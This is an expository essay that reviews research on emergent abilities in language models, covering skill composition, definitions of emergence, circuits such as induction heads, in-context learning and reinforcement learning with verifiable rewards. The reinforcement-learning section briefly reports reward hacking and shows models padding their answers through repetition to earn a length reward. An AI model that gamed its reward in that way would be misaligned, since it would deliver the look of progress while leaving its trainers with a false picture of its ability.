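In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tested whether models learn component skills before the combinations that require them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and chained them into 38 combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested several open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a task as learned once exact-match accuracy passed a fixed level, 80 per cent in the main comparison.

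In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in three before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter. Tasks appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The orders agreed considerably less when Liu and colleagues instead measured when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

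These results support the idea that complex abilities build on simpler ones, but less strongly than the count of 54 suggests. Combined tasks are generally harder, so they would tend to appear later even if they did not build on the simpler skills. A combined task that appears at the same checkpoint as its part also counts in favour of the hypothesis. Every task used exact match, so the study provides little evidence about whether the combined abilities appeared more suddenly than their parts.

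Simple tasks alone also did not predict combined tasks well. Liu and colleagues forecast a combined task's learning curve from tasks that the model represents similarly internally. When they used only simple tasks instead of both simple and combined ones, the error rose for every model they tested. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, the average error rose from 7 to 21 percentage points. This suggests that combined tasks share something that the simple tasks lack, perhaps the skill of combining itself.

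*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points to such a skill. When a prompt gives examples of simple tasks and of their combination, a model has to recognise that the task is a combination and match each skill to the right step. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) derives a related result for deep linear networks, which are simplified networks whose learning can be analysed mathematically. A network can learn both premises of an inference and still fail to combine them, and a single linking fact can then make many new inferences available at once. Similarly, someone who knows the members of two families can work out how dozens of people are related on learning of one marriage between them. In this case the jump comes from the structure of what the network has learned and does not require multiplying gradually improving skills.

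Skills are also not always independent, although the multiplication rule assumes they are. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small models to add numbers and write the digits of the answer in reverse order. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3, the models failed to learn the lower digits too. A person adding from right to left would need only the lower digits of the two numbers to work out the lower digits of the answer. The study also found that when models learn to compare and sort numbers, skills learned at the same time can interfere with one another, and this can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

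Not every component skill improves smoothly, either. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), small models learned distinct skills in the same order across random seeds, and drops or plateaus in the loss marked the stages. The earliest skill was predicting punctuation and equals signs, and some later skills developed more gradually. If a component skill appears suddenly, a jump in performance on the combined task may reflect when the model acquired the last skill it needed.

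### How this differs from the metric argument

The exponent in q⁴ counts skills, while the exponent in p^L, the formula behind the metric argument, counts tokens. A researcher can give partial credit for correct tokens, but an answer that depends on four skills may be a single letter, with no correct part to credit.

A continuous metric may not remove such a jump. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly if it has all four skills and otherwise gives each option a probability of 0.25. As its chance of having each skill rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its average probability for the right answer rises from about 0.26 to 0.30, 0.43 and 0.74. The loss calculated from these averages falls by 0.15, then 0.37, then 0.55, so the improvement still accelerates. A researcher would have to test the four skills separately to see the steady progress.

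Wu and Lo's explanation also differs from the metric argument because they found opposing trends while already using a continuous score. They would separate the questions by difficulty, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues would change how each answer is scored. The two explanations can still overlap, because the U shape is weaker under plain accuracy and so depends partly on the score.

Problems that combine more skills usually also have longer solutions, which makes the effects of length and structure easy to confuse. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) separated them with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The study represented each solution as a tree of operations. For example, ((a + b) + c) + d and (a + b) + (c + d) contain the same number of operations but form different trees. The study attributed the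 difficulty of extending a model's abilities through reinforcement learning to the structure of the combination, which a formula based only on answer length would not capture.

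## The view that emergence requires an internal mechanism

The arguments from scale, metrics, loss and task difficulty are all attempts to explain the shape of a performance curve. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that the shape of the curve, smooth or abrupt, cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. They take the word "emergence" from complex systems research, where it applies when people can describe and predict a system much more simply than by tracking all its parts.

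One of their examples is water flowing through a pipe. A physicist could in principle track the position and momentum of every molecule, but an engineer can predict the flow from bulk quantities such as pressure. These quantities "screen off" the molecules, meaning that once they are known, also knowing where each molecule is barely improves the prediction. In a language model, the small parts are the weights, or parameters, and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt. An ability would be emergent if a few internal variables explained the behaviour so well that the individual weights no longer mattered for predicting it.

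Under this definition, a sudden jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last control loop. Its performance then rises abruptly, but nobody would call the rise emergent. They also reject double descent as evidence of emergence, because ordinary linear regression can show the same pattern.

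### The five conditions

According to Krakauer and colleagues, the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more generic parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation that needs a new description |
| Compression | The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently |
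| Novel bases | The system discovers a small internal "alphabet" with which it encodes regularities |
| Generalisation | Capabilities that arose from one task help with different tasks |

The last condition on the list does not mention internal organisation, so any model that reuses a skill would meet it. The argument around the list is stricter because it separately requires researchers, at minimum, to identify the simpler variables inside the system and show that these predict its behaviour.

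### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in systems

Krakauer and colleagues require stronger evidence of emergence in language models than in crystals. In what they call knowledge-out emergence, complex behaviour comes from simple interactions among simple, nearly identical parts. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this.

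Knowledge-in systems, such as brains, economies and language models, absorb structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually, using text that already contains a great deal of knowledge. With enough parameters, a language model might match the regularities in that text one by one and never form a simpler internal model of them. It could then perform very well without emergence in this sense.

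Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties. Each bird in a flock keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock avoids obstacles. Researchers can describe both these local rules and the pattern they produce, but for most abilities of language models they know only the performance. Comparing a jump in scores to water freezing is also weak, because temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" covers billions of parameters and a vast body of text.

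Users can also predict what an engineered device will do without knowing how its small parts work, as they do with a calculator. Krakauer and colleagues say that because designers intended the behaviour of such devices, people rarely call them emergent. A language model's designers intend it to predict the next token, and it is unclear whether they also intended the mechanisms it develops while learning to do so.

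### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues would count even an ability with a suitable mechanism as only an emergent capability. They reserve "emergent intelligence" for using simplified internal concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. For example, physicists apply the inverse square law, with small changes, to gravity, electrostatics and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods but can't adapt them to new purposes.

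Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that emergent intelligence was unproven in language models. Their standard includes economy of effort, so a model that solved every problem inefficiently might still fail it. They also describe an experiment in which monkeys and humans learned associations between symbols by trial and error and developed a particular pattern of brain activity. Spoken instructions could produce the same pattern in humans within minutes. A language model can also follow a new instruction immediately, but in their view nobody had shown that understanding the instruction reorganises its internal representations in a comparable way.

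### Three questions to ask about an ability

Berti and colleagues adopted much of this argument in the revised version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They turn it into three questions about an ability:

- Does a simple circuit track the ability?
- Does intervening on the circuit change the behaviour?
- Does the circuit screen off the weights, so that they are redundant for predicting the behaviour?

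A correlation is enough to answer the first question. The second requires an experiment, because a model may contain information it does not use. The third is the hardest, because a researcher must predict the model's behaviour from the circuit's few variables and show that more detail would hardly improve the prediction.

Researchers found an internal representation of the board in OthelloGPT, a model trained only on legal moves in the game Othello. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as a possible case of emergence through compression. But a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that it causes the model's predictions.

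The revised survey applies its own test inconsistently. It says that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, but its next section still describes emergent abilities as appearing abruptly at a certain scale.

### A circuit for symbolic abstraction

The best-studied case is symbolic abstraction, one of the manifestations of emergence in the taxonomy. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models two examples of a pattern and an incomplete third. The pattern was either ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, or ABB, in which it repeats the second. The items were random tokens, so knowing which tokens usually occur together did not help. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters completed 95 per cent of the patterns correctly.

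Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the items in each example and mark the third as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict whether the missing item is an A or a B.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills that role in the incomplete example and make it the answer.

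The researchers found the heads by copying activations from one prompt into another. For example, the first prompt might be "ka ti ka, lo mu lo, re so" (ABA) and the second "ti ka ka, mu lo lo, so re" (ABB). The correct next syllable is "re" in both, and the complete examples in both end in "ka" and "lo". If a head represents only the syllable at the end of an example, copying its activations from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it represents the syllable's role in the pattern, the model should treat the first prompt as ABB and favour "so". Copying activations from a relatively small set of heads had this second effect.

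The researchers also disabled heads. When they started with those that had shown the strongest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the weakest heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

The heads' activations carried some information about the particular tokens as well as their roles. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a decoder, a simple classifier, to tell ABA from ABB using the activations, then tested it on prompts made of entirely different tokens. It was right more than 98 per cent of the time for both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Part of the activations must represent the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens.

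These experiments answer the first two questions well for this task, but only partly answer the third. The decoder shows that a simple variable exists, but not how much of the model's behaviour it predicts. Someone who knew nothing about the circuit could predict 95 per cent of the answers by assuming that the model always completes the pattern correctly. To screen off the weights, the circuit's variables would also have to predict when the model fails, and the tokens and other activations would have to add almost nothing to the prediction.

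Yang and colleagues then examined 12 more models. Those from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families were nearly perfect on the task with ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The researchers suggest that the mechanism may appear only above a certain model or data size. Model size alone is a doubtful explanation. The smallest Gemma model has about 2 billion parameters, not many more than the largest GPT-2, but Google trained it on far more text.

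The same three stages appeared in analogies between strings of letters and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. In the verbal analogies, however, the heads that mattered for one relation often mattered little for another. The models seem to use the same strategy across tasks but with partly different heads, which makes it harder to give a single compact description.

### Running totals in arithmetic

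Some models can add a long list of numbers without writing any intermediate steps. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *States Hidden in Hidden States* that these models keep a running total in their activations. In the sum 13 + 24 + 41, the activations at the second plus sign would represent 37, and the model would later add 41 to it. In their tests, small models had close to zero accuracy on sums of eight numbers, while larger ones were right more than half the time.

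To look for the totals, Chen and colleagues trained probes, which are small networks trained to predict a quantity from a model's activations. They studied Qwen with 72 billion parameters most closely. With ten possible totals, guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The best probe accuracy in the later layers was 100 per cent at the second plus sign, 99 at the third, 74 at the fourth, 62 at the fifth and 37 at the equals sign. The model's record of the total therefore got worse as the sum went on.

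Separate probes for each digit could decode the units first, then the tens and then the hundreds as the calculation passed through the layers. People add columns of figures in the same order. The accuracy for the whole number equalled the product of the accuracies for its digits, which suggests that the model represents the digits separately.

A probe with a hidden layer might do some of the addition itself if the activations contained only the separate numbers. Simpler probes without a hidden layer also worked in much of the network, which makes this less likely. So there is fairly good evidence that the activations track running totals, but this doesn't show that the model uses them. When Chen and colleagues told the model to ignore the sum and answer "apple", probes still read the total from the first ten layers as accurately as before, but less accurately from the later layers.

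To test whether the model uses the information held at plus signs, Chen and colleagues prevented everything after the first plus sign from drawing directly on the first number, so information about that number could reach the answer only through the plus sign. The model still solved some sums of single-digit numbers, but its accuracy dropped significantly. They take this as evidence that the model uses the information at plus signs.

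That is weak evidence for running totals, because at the first plus sign the model has read only one number and has nothing to add it to. A better experiment would change the stored total at the second plus sign from 37 to 47 and check whether the final answer rises by 10. The study answers the first question for a narrow task but provides little evidence on the second. It doesn't answer the third, because the totals that the probes recovered from the later layers were too inaccurate to replace the rest of the network.

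### Objections to the test

The most obvious objection is that the test is too strict to be much use yet. The revised version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* acknowledges that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list remain untested against it. For those abilities, the lack of a known mechanism reflects the state of research more than the models themselves. There is also no agreement on how accurate a simple description must be to make the weights redundant. Some abilities may have no such description. Krakauer and colleagues themselves quote researchers at Anthropic who found "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in simple contexts. An ability that depended on thousands of small tricks would fail the test, however useful or unexpected it was.

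The test may also be too permissive for studying emergence with scale. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template and continue it correctly. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models with the smallest GPT-2's architecture on ABA and ABB patterns. These models developed symbol abstraction heads, although they applied the rule differently from the large models that Yang and colleagues studied. The original GPT-2 of the same size had shown no robust sign of the mechanism.

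Li and Webb found that the variety of the training data mattered most. They switched a model's internal representation of the role between A and B and measured the flip rate, which is how often the model's answer changed to the one the opposite rule would give. The flip rate was near zero for models trained on 200 examples and reached 100 per cent for those trained on 100,000. It was also high in networks without attention heads, so the mechanism does not depend on the transformer design that language models use. If a small network can acquire such a mechanism from better data, finding one in a large model does not show that size produced it.

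The same experiments support the central claim of Krakauer and colleagues that performance alone cannot show whether an ability is emergent. In some training sets, Li and Webb gave each token a fixed role, so a model could answer by remembering which tokens were As and which were Bs. In others, tokens could fill either role. Models trained either way were almost perfect on new problems of the same kind, so an accuracy curve would not have distinguished them. But the flip rate was near zero for models trained on fixed roles and 98 per cent for the others.

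A change in mechanism can also come after the change in performance. When Li and Webb used small vocabularies, the models first solved the task without the symbolic mechanism, and the flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. A developer tracking accuracy would have missed this change, but tracking the mechanism would not have helped forecast the ability, because the models could already do the task.

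## The view that emergent abilities are in-context learning

The taxonomy treats in-context learning as just one manifestation of emergence. Lu and colleagues gave it a much larger role in their 2023 paper "Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" If they are right, a model that seems to acquire dozens of abilities has mostly acquired the single ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

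The argument for this view starts with few-shot tests, which include solved examples in the prompt. Many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues collected come from such tests. A high score could mean that the model can do the task, or that it can work out what to do from the examples. The revised version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes how Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two. They tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and examined the effects of examples, instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting separately.

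Without examples, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which depends on remembered facts, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of language more than reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities involving reasoning depend on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improves scores without producing genuine reasoning.

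A model may also fail without examples because it does not recognise the task. A model without instruction tuning may respond to a bare question with more questions. This objection is weaker for the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to answer questions.

The GPT-3 results on addition are a bigger problem for the argument. All eight models received the same 50 examples, but only the largest did well on three-digit sums, so something else had to improve with size. OpenAI's paper also reports that the largest model solved 34 per cent of these problems without any examples, although guessing would almost never give the right sum.

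### Models that work without examples

Newer models depend much less on examples. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model advised users to describe the problem directly, because examples in the prompt consistently made R1's performance worse. This is strong evidence that a language model can reason without examples in its prompt.

R1 is weaker evidence about what pre-training alone produces, because DeepSeek trained it further with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. That training may have built into its parameters what older models got from examples. A defender of Lu and colleagues could also say that instructions serve the same function as examples, and that a model learns in context from its own chain of thought. But if in-context learning covers every use of the text in front of the model, almost no result could count against the theory.

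Berti and colleagues reply to Lu and colleagues by citing benchmark scores of 96.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the GSM8K word problems and 87.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3 on a set of PhD-level science questions. They do not say whether the prompts contained examples, so the scores as presented are not enough to answer the argument. Even scores obtained without examples would not show whether the ability came from pre-training or from later training. To answer the argument properly, they would need to test the same model with and without examples, before and after each stage of training.

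The 2025 version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* makes the better objection that Lu and colleagues relied on threshold metrics. Examples show the model which answer format to use, so they can raise its score on such a metric without improving its reasoning.

### Induction heads

In-context learning also needs an explanation of its own. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most of it comes from induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token which followed it will follow again. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the process works as follows:

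1. In an earlier layer, another head copies information about each token into the next one. The first "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a token that carries this information and finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

Repeating the process gives "on the mat". The process also works on random tokens, so it does not depend on having memorized which words usually occur together. A standard model needs at least two layers to do this, because the induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

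Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed over the same period, and the loss curve had a small bump during it.

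To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could use information about the preceding token directly. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and larger ones developed it earlier. Disabling the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. The researchers did not disable heads in these models and had only about 15 checkpoints of each, so another mechanism that formed in the same period could account for part of the improvement.

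After the jump, the difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training and was about the same in models of very different sizes. By this measure, in-context learning does not emerge with scale among models with more than one layer. This counts against Lu and colleagues' view, because an ability that small and large models have to the same degree cannot explain why only the large ones can do a task.

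However, the measure may hide a difference between small and large models, because large models already predict the 50th token better, which makes the same further reduction in loss harder for them. Their induction heads can also match patterns more loosely. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues tested one such head on lines like "June grape: 1" and "July bird: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is a fruit or an animal. At each colon, about 65 per cent of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same kind, even though the words differed. Another head matched words across English, French and German.

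It is less clear that induction heads carry out every abstract task. According to Berti and colleagues, the symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues found barely overlap with ordinary induction heads (correlation of 0.11).

### Training data that favours in-context learning

A suitable architecture does not guarantee that a model will learn in context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small models on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a final image for the model to label. Each character usually kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the label or find it earlier in the sequence.

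The researchers tested these two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they used new characters and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence, so the model had to use the examples. To test memory, they used familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

In-context learning improved when more of the training sequences were bursty, meaning the same character appeared several times close together. It also improved as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Both conditions were necessary. Giving a character several possible labels or using more varied drawings of it also helped. Ordinary text has similar properties. A rare surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages, and many words change meaning with context.

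In most of these experiments, better in-context learning came with worse memory. The model did both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare. In the best case, the tenth most common character appeared about a tenth as often as the most common one, which is close to the pattern of word frequencies in many languages. The model memorised the common characters and used the examples in its context for new ones.

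Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, did not develop in-context learning when trained on the same data, although they had as many parameters. This is good evidence that architecture and data can determine whether a model of a given size learns in context. The main limitation of this evidence is that the task was far simpler than predicting ordinary text.

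### A plateau followed by a jump

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why in-context learning appears suddenly during training. Attention is sparse when a head concentrates on a few tokens, as induction heads do. In the paper's simplest task, a model reads T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the answer depends only on the last token. The model must learn which token matters and how to calculate the answer from it.

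At first, the model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token receives only 1/T of it. The weights that calculate the answer therefore improve slowly. Until they have improved, attending to the right token hardly reduces the error, so attention barely changes. Once both begin to improve, each speeds up the other. If w is the progress of the weights and a is the extra attention score of the relevant token, the early stage of training approximately follows

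dw/dt = (1 + a)/(T√d)

da/dt = w/(T√d)

Both w and a start at zero, and w must grow before a can. Suppose there are 512 tokens of 64 numbers each. After T√d units of training time, w is at about 15 per cent of its final value according to these equations, while the relevant token's share of attention has risen only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The error has fallen by only about 0.1 per cent, even though the weights have already improved considerably.

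In simulations, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to T√d, so it doubled when the number of tokens (T) doubled or when the number of entries in each token (d) quadrupled. If the relevant token appeared B times in the sequence, the plateau was about B times shorter, because that token received B times as much attention from the start. This probably helps explain why bursty data favoured in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

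Zucchet and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer models on a task that requires an induction head. The prompt listed pairs of tokens and then repeated the first token of one pair, and the model had to give the second token of that pair. Accuracy again stayed flat and then jumped. Doubling the number of pairs made the flat period nearly five times longer, perhaps because the model had to learn two sparse attention patterns together.

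Repetition within prompts made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and repeating some tokens more often across prompts made it appear up to twice as soon. With too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent answer, that failed on ordinary prompts.

The theory explains jumps during training, but Zucchet and colleagues say its relation to jumps with model size is unclear. The two kinds of jump could be connected when researchers plot scores against compute, which combines model size and training time. A model whose training ended during the plateau would appear to lack the ability, even if a little more training would have produced it.

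### Swapped and arbitrary labels

Size has a clearer effect when the examples in a prompt conflict with what a model has already learned. Berti and colleagues describe a 2023 study of such cases by Jerry Wei and colleagues. One test swapped the labels in the examples, so a prompt might label favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". Small models tended to keep to the usual meanings, while larger ones followed the swapped labels if the prompt contained enough examples.

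In another test, the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that the models got no help from the labels' meanings. Larger models did better on this test too. Instruction tuning improved performance with arbitrary symbols but made models less likely to follow swapped labels. Only the largest models did better than chance on a more abstract test, sorting long lists of numbers into two classes.

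A falling score on swapped labels may mean that the model has become better at judging the tone of reviews and still ignores the examples. A model that recognises the tone of 90 per cent of reviews and ignores the examples will score 10 per cent, while one that guesses will score 50. Replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols avoids this problem, but a model that judges tone better still has an advantage.

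These results suggest that larger models make better use of examples, even though small models can already continue a repeated sequence. So if in-context learning underlies other emergent abilities, we still need to explain why it improves with size.

### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose in-context learning as training continues. Chan and colleagues saw some of their models shift from using the examples in the prompt to using memory. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning could appear and then disappear, and in 2025 they traced the change inside a two-layer model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes their findings.

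The model learned from bursty sequences like those in Chan and colleagues' experiments. Early in training, first-layer heads attached information about each character image to the label after it. Second-layer heads then found the label whose character matched the final one and copied it, as induction heads do. Later, the first-layer heads attended to the current token instead of the previous one. The second-layer heads still copied a label from the sequence, but it was now the label that the model had learned to associate with the final character. This works for familiar characters but fails for new characters with random labels.

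The two strategies use the same second-layer heads, so progress on one helps the other, but they compete in the first layer, where only one pattern of attention can dominate. According to Singh and colleagues, in-context learning appears temporarily because it forms quickly and is a step towards the final strategy. When they made the final image an exact copy of one in the examples, in-context learning persisted in both the small model and a 12-layer one.

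A scale threshold cannot describe this pattern, because the model loses the ability during training while its size stays the same. Someone who tested only the finished model would conclude that a model of that size could not learn in context.

The same fading may be uncommon in ordinary language models. In Singh and colleagues' task, each character kept the same label, so memorising the labels eventually worked well. In ordinary text, new names and conventions keep appearing, and a model can learn them only from context. Olsson and colleagues found no decline in in-context learning on their measure, though Elhady and colleagues found that switching the language of the training data could severely damage it.

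### Its place in the taxonomy

The term "in-context learning" can refer to a model's ability to use new examples or to the internal mechanism that makes this possible. The difference matters because Singh and colleagues' experiments show that a model can lose the mechanism that handled new characters and still label familiar ones correctly, so its score on the training task would not reveal the loss.

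In-context learning is an ability, so it belongs among the manifestations. It is also a mechanism that contributes to other entries in the table, because many of the reported emergent abilities come from tests with examples in the prompt. The 2025 version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* does not settle on either role. It lists in-context learning in its table as one manifestation among several, but in its conclusion calls it a "distinct phenomenon" that needs separate study.

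Lu and colleagues' results support listing in-context learning among the origins of emergent abilities, but only as a partial cause. In-context learning accounts for some of the gap between scores with and without examples, but it does not explain why smaller GPT-3 models failed at addition when given the same 50 examples, or how R1 solves problems without examples.

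## Whether reinforcement learning and agents add new abilities

The reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used to train R1 may have created the model's ability to reason, or it may have made an ability from pre-training more reliable. It is similarly hard to tell where an agent's abilities come from, because the software around the model can account for much of what the whole system does.

### Training on checkable answers

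Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, for example by running code on tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case, R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. DeepSeek started with a pre-trained model, V3-Base, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. It used a template to prompt the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for following the template, but not for the quality of its reasoning. It did not use another neural network to judge the answers, because it had found that this led to reward hacking in large training runs.

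At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, gives each answer an advantage relative to the other answers to the same problem:

A = (reward − average of the 16 rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

The algorithm then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 answers follow the template and four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes strongly. If all 16 are wrong, they all have an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

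Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model's solutions grew steadily longer and more often included checks and alternative approaches. At one point, in what DeepSeek called an "aha moment", the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work.

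These habits are emergent in the implicit sense, since training didn't directly reward checking or starting again. The evidence that they appeared suddenly is weaker. The clearest jump in accuracy and answer length came at step 8,200, after DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. A rise in the use of one word also doesn't show that the model's reasoning changed at the same moment.

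### Rewards for longer reasoning

Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, tested whether a reward for correct answers is enough to produce such habits. They compared it with a mixed reward:

R = 0.8 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × E

Here E is an exploration reward that does not depend on correctness. In the simplest version, E is −C divided by the length of the answer, where C is a positive constant, so longer answers earn a higher reward. In another version, GPT-4o judged the effort and creativity of the reasoning.

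With the correctness reward alone, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) did not develop a habit of searching for other approaches, while Qwen2.5 (7 billion) developed one in mathematics but not in programming. With the length reward, all the models began to check their work, backtrack and consider alternatives. One problem was to find the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. The Llama model trained only for correctness miscounted and answered 2/9. The one trained with the length reward found the right answer, 1/2, and confirmed it in other ways.

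This is good evidence that the choice of reward and the starting model both matter. It is weaker evidence that the behaviours appeared unprompted, because models rewarded for length can easily earn that reward by rechecking an answer. In many cases the models also earned it by repeating themselves.

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy less than the headline result suggests. Llama's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 50.6 to 73.4 per cent. Fine-tuning on long solutions written by another reasoning model added 19.6 points, and reinforcement learning added the last 3.2. The revised version of *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* wrongly credits the whole gain to the length reward, although this run used GPT-4o's judgements instead of that reward. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, which was not fine-tuned on such solutions, improved from 13.3 to 23.3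 per cent on AIME 2024, or from four problems to seven.

Ye and colleagues call a behaviour emergent if a model does not show it in ordinary chain-of-thought answers. They do not claim that the behaviours were new to the models, and they say that backtracking and self-correction already occur in pre-training text, though less often than straightforward reasoning.

### Procedures first, strategy later

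*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides reinforcement learning into two overlapping phases. A model first becomes reliable at procedures such as arithmetic and substitution. After that, most of its improvement comes from using a wider range of strategies.

To separate planning from execution, the researchers searched a large collection of successful solutions for phrases of three to five words and grouped those with similar meanings. They classified groups that appeared in many different solutions, such as variants of "let's try a different approach", as planning and everything else as execution.

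In eight models followed through training, perplexity on execution tokens typically dropped sharply at the start and then levelled off, while the variety of planning phrases grew over a longer period, along with accuracy and solution length. In some stronger models the initial drop was brief or absent, presumably because they could already carry out the procedures.

The evidence for the second phase is stronger than the evidence for the first. Falling perplexity shows that a model has become more certain of its calculations, but not that it gets more of them right. GPT-4o sorted the models' failures by cause, and its labels show that planning errors fell more than other errors. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the other errors did not fall at all.

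Wang and colleagues then changed GRPO to concentrate on planning. Their method, HICRA, adds 20 per cent of an advantage's absolute size to each planning token, so an advantage of 1 becomes 1.2 and one of −1 becomes −0.8. The 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 scored 9.4 per cent on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning, 24.9 after GRPO and 31.0 after HICRA. Across five language models and six benchmarks, HICRA beat GRPO in 27 of 30 comparisons. These results support the claim that planning matters. But the formula raises the advantage of planning tokens even when they make no difference to the result, so the greater variety of planning under HICRA is not independent evidence for the theory.

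Even in this account of emergent planning, Wang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning rediscovers and uses a structure the model inherited from human-written solutions, rather than inventing the strategies.

### How often the base model already succeeds

To test whether reinforcement learning created an ability, researchers give the base model, the version before that training, many attempts at each problem. They then compare it with the trained model by pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

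Suppose a model finds the answer to a problem in 2 per cent of attempts. It has a 28 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 16 attempts, 73 per cent in 64, and more than 99 per cent in 256. If training raises its success rate per attempt to 60 per cent, users will see what looks like a new ability, although the base model would almost always have found the answer within 256 attempts.

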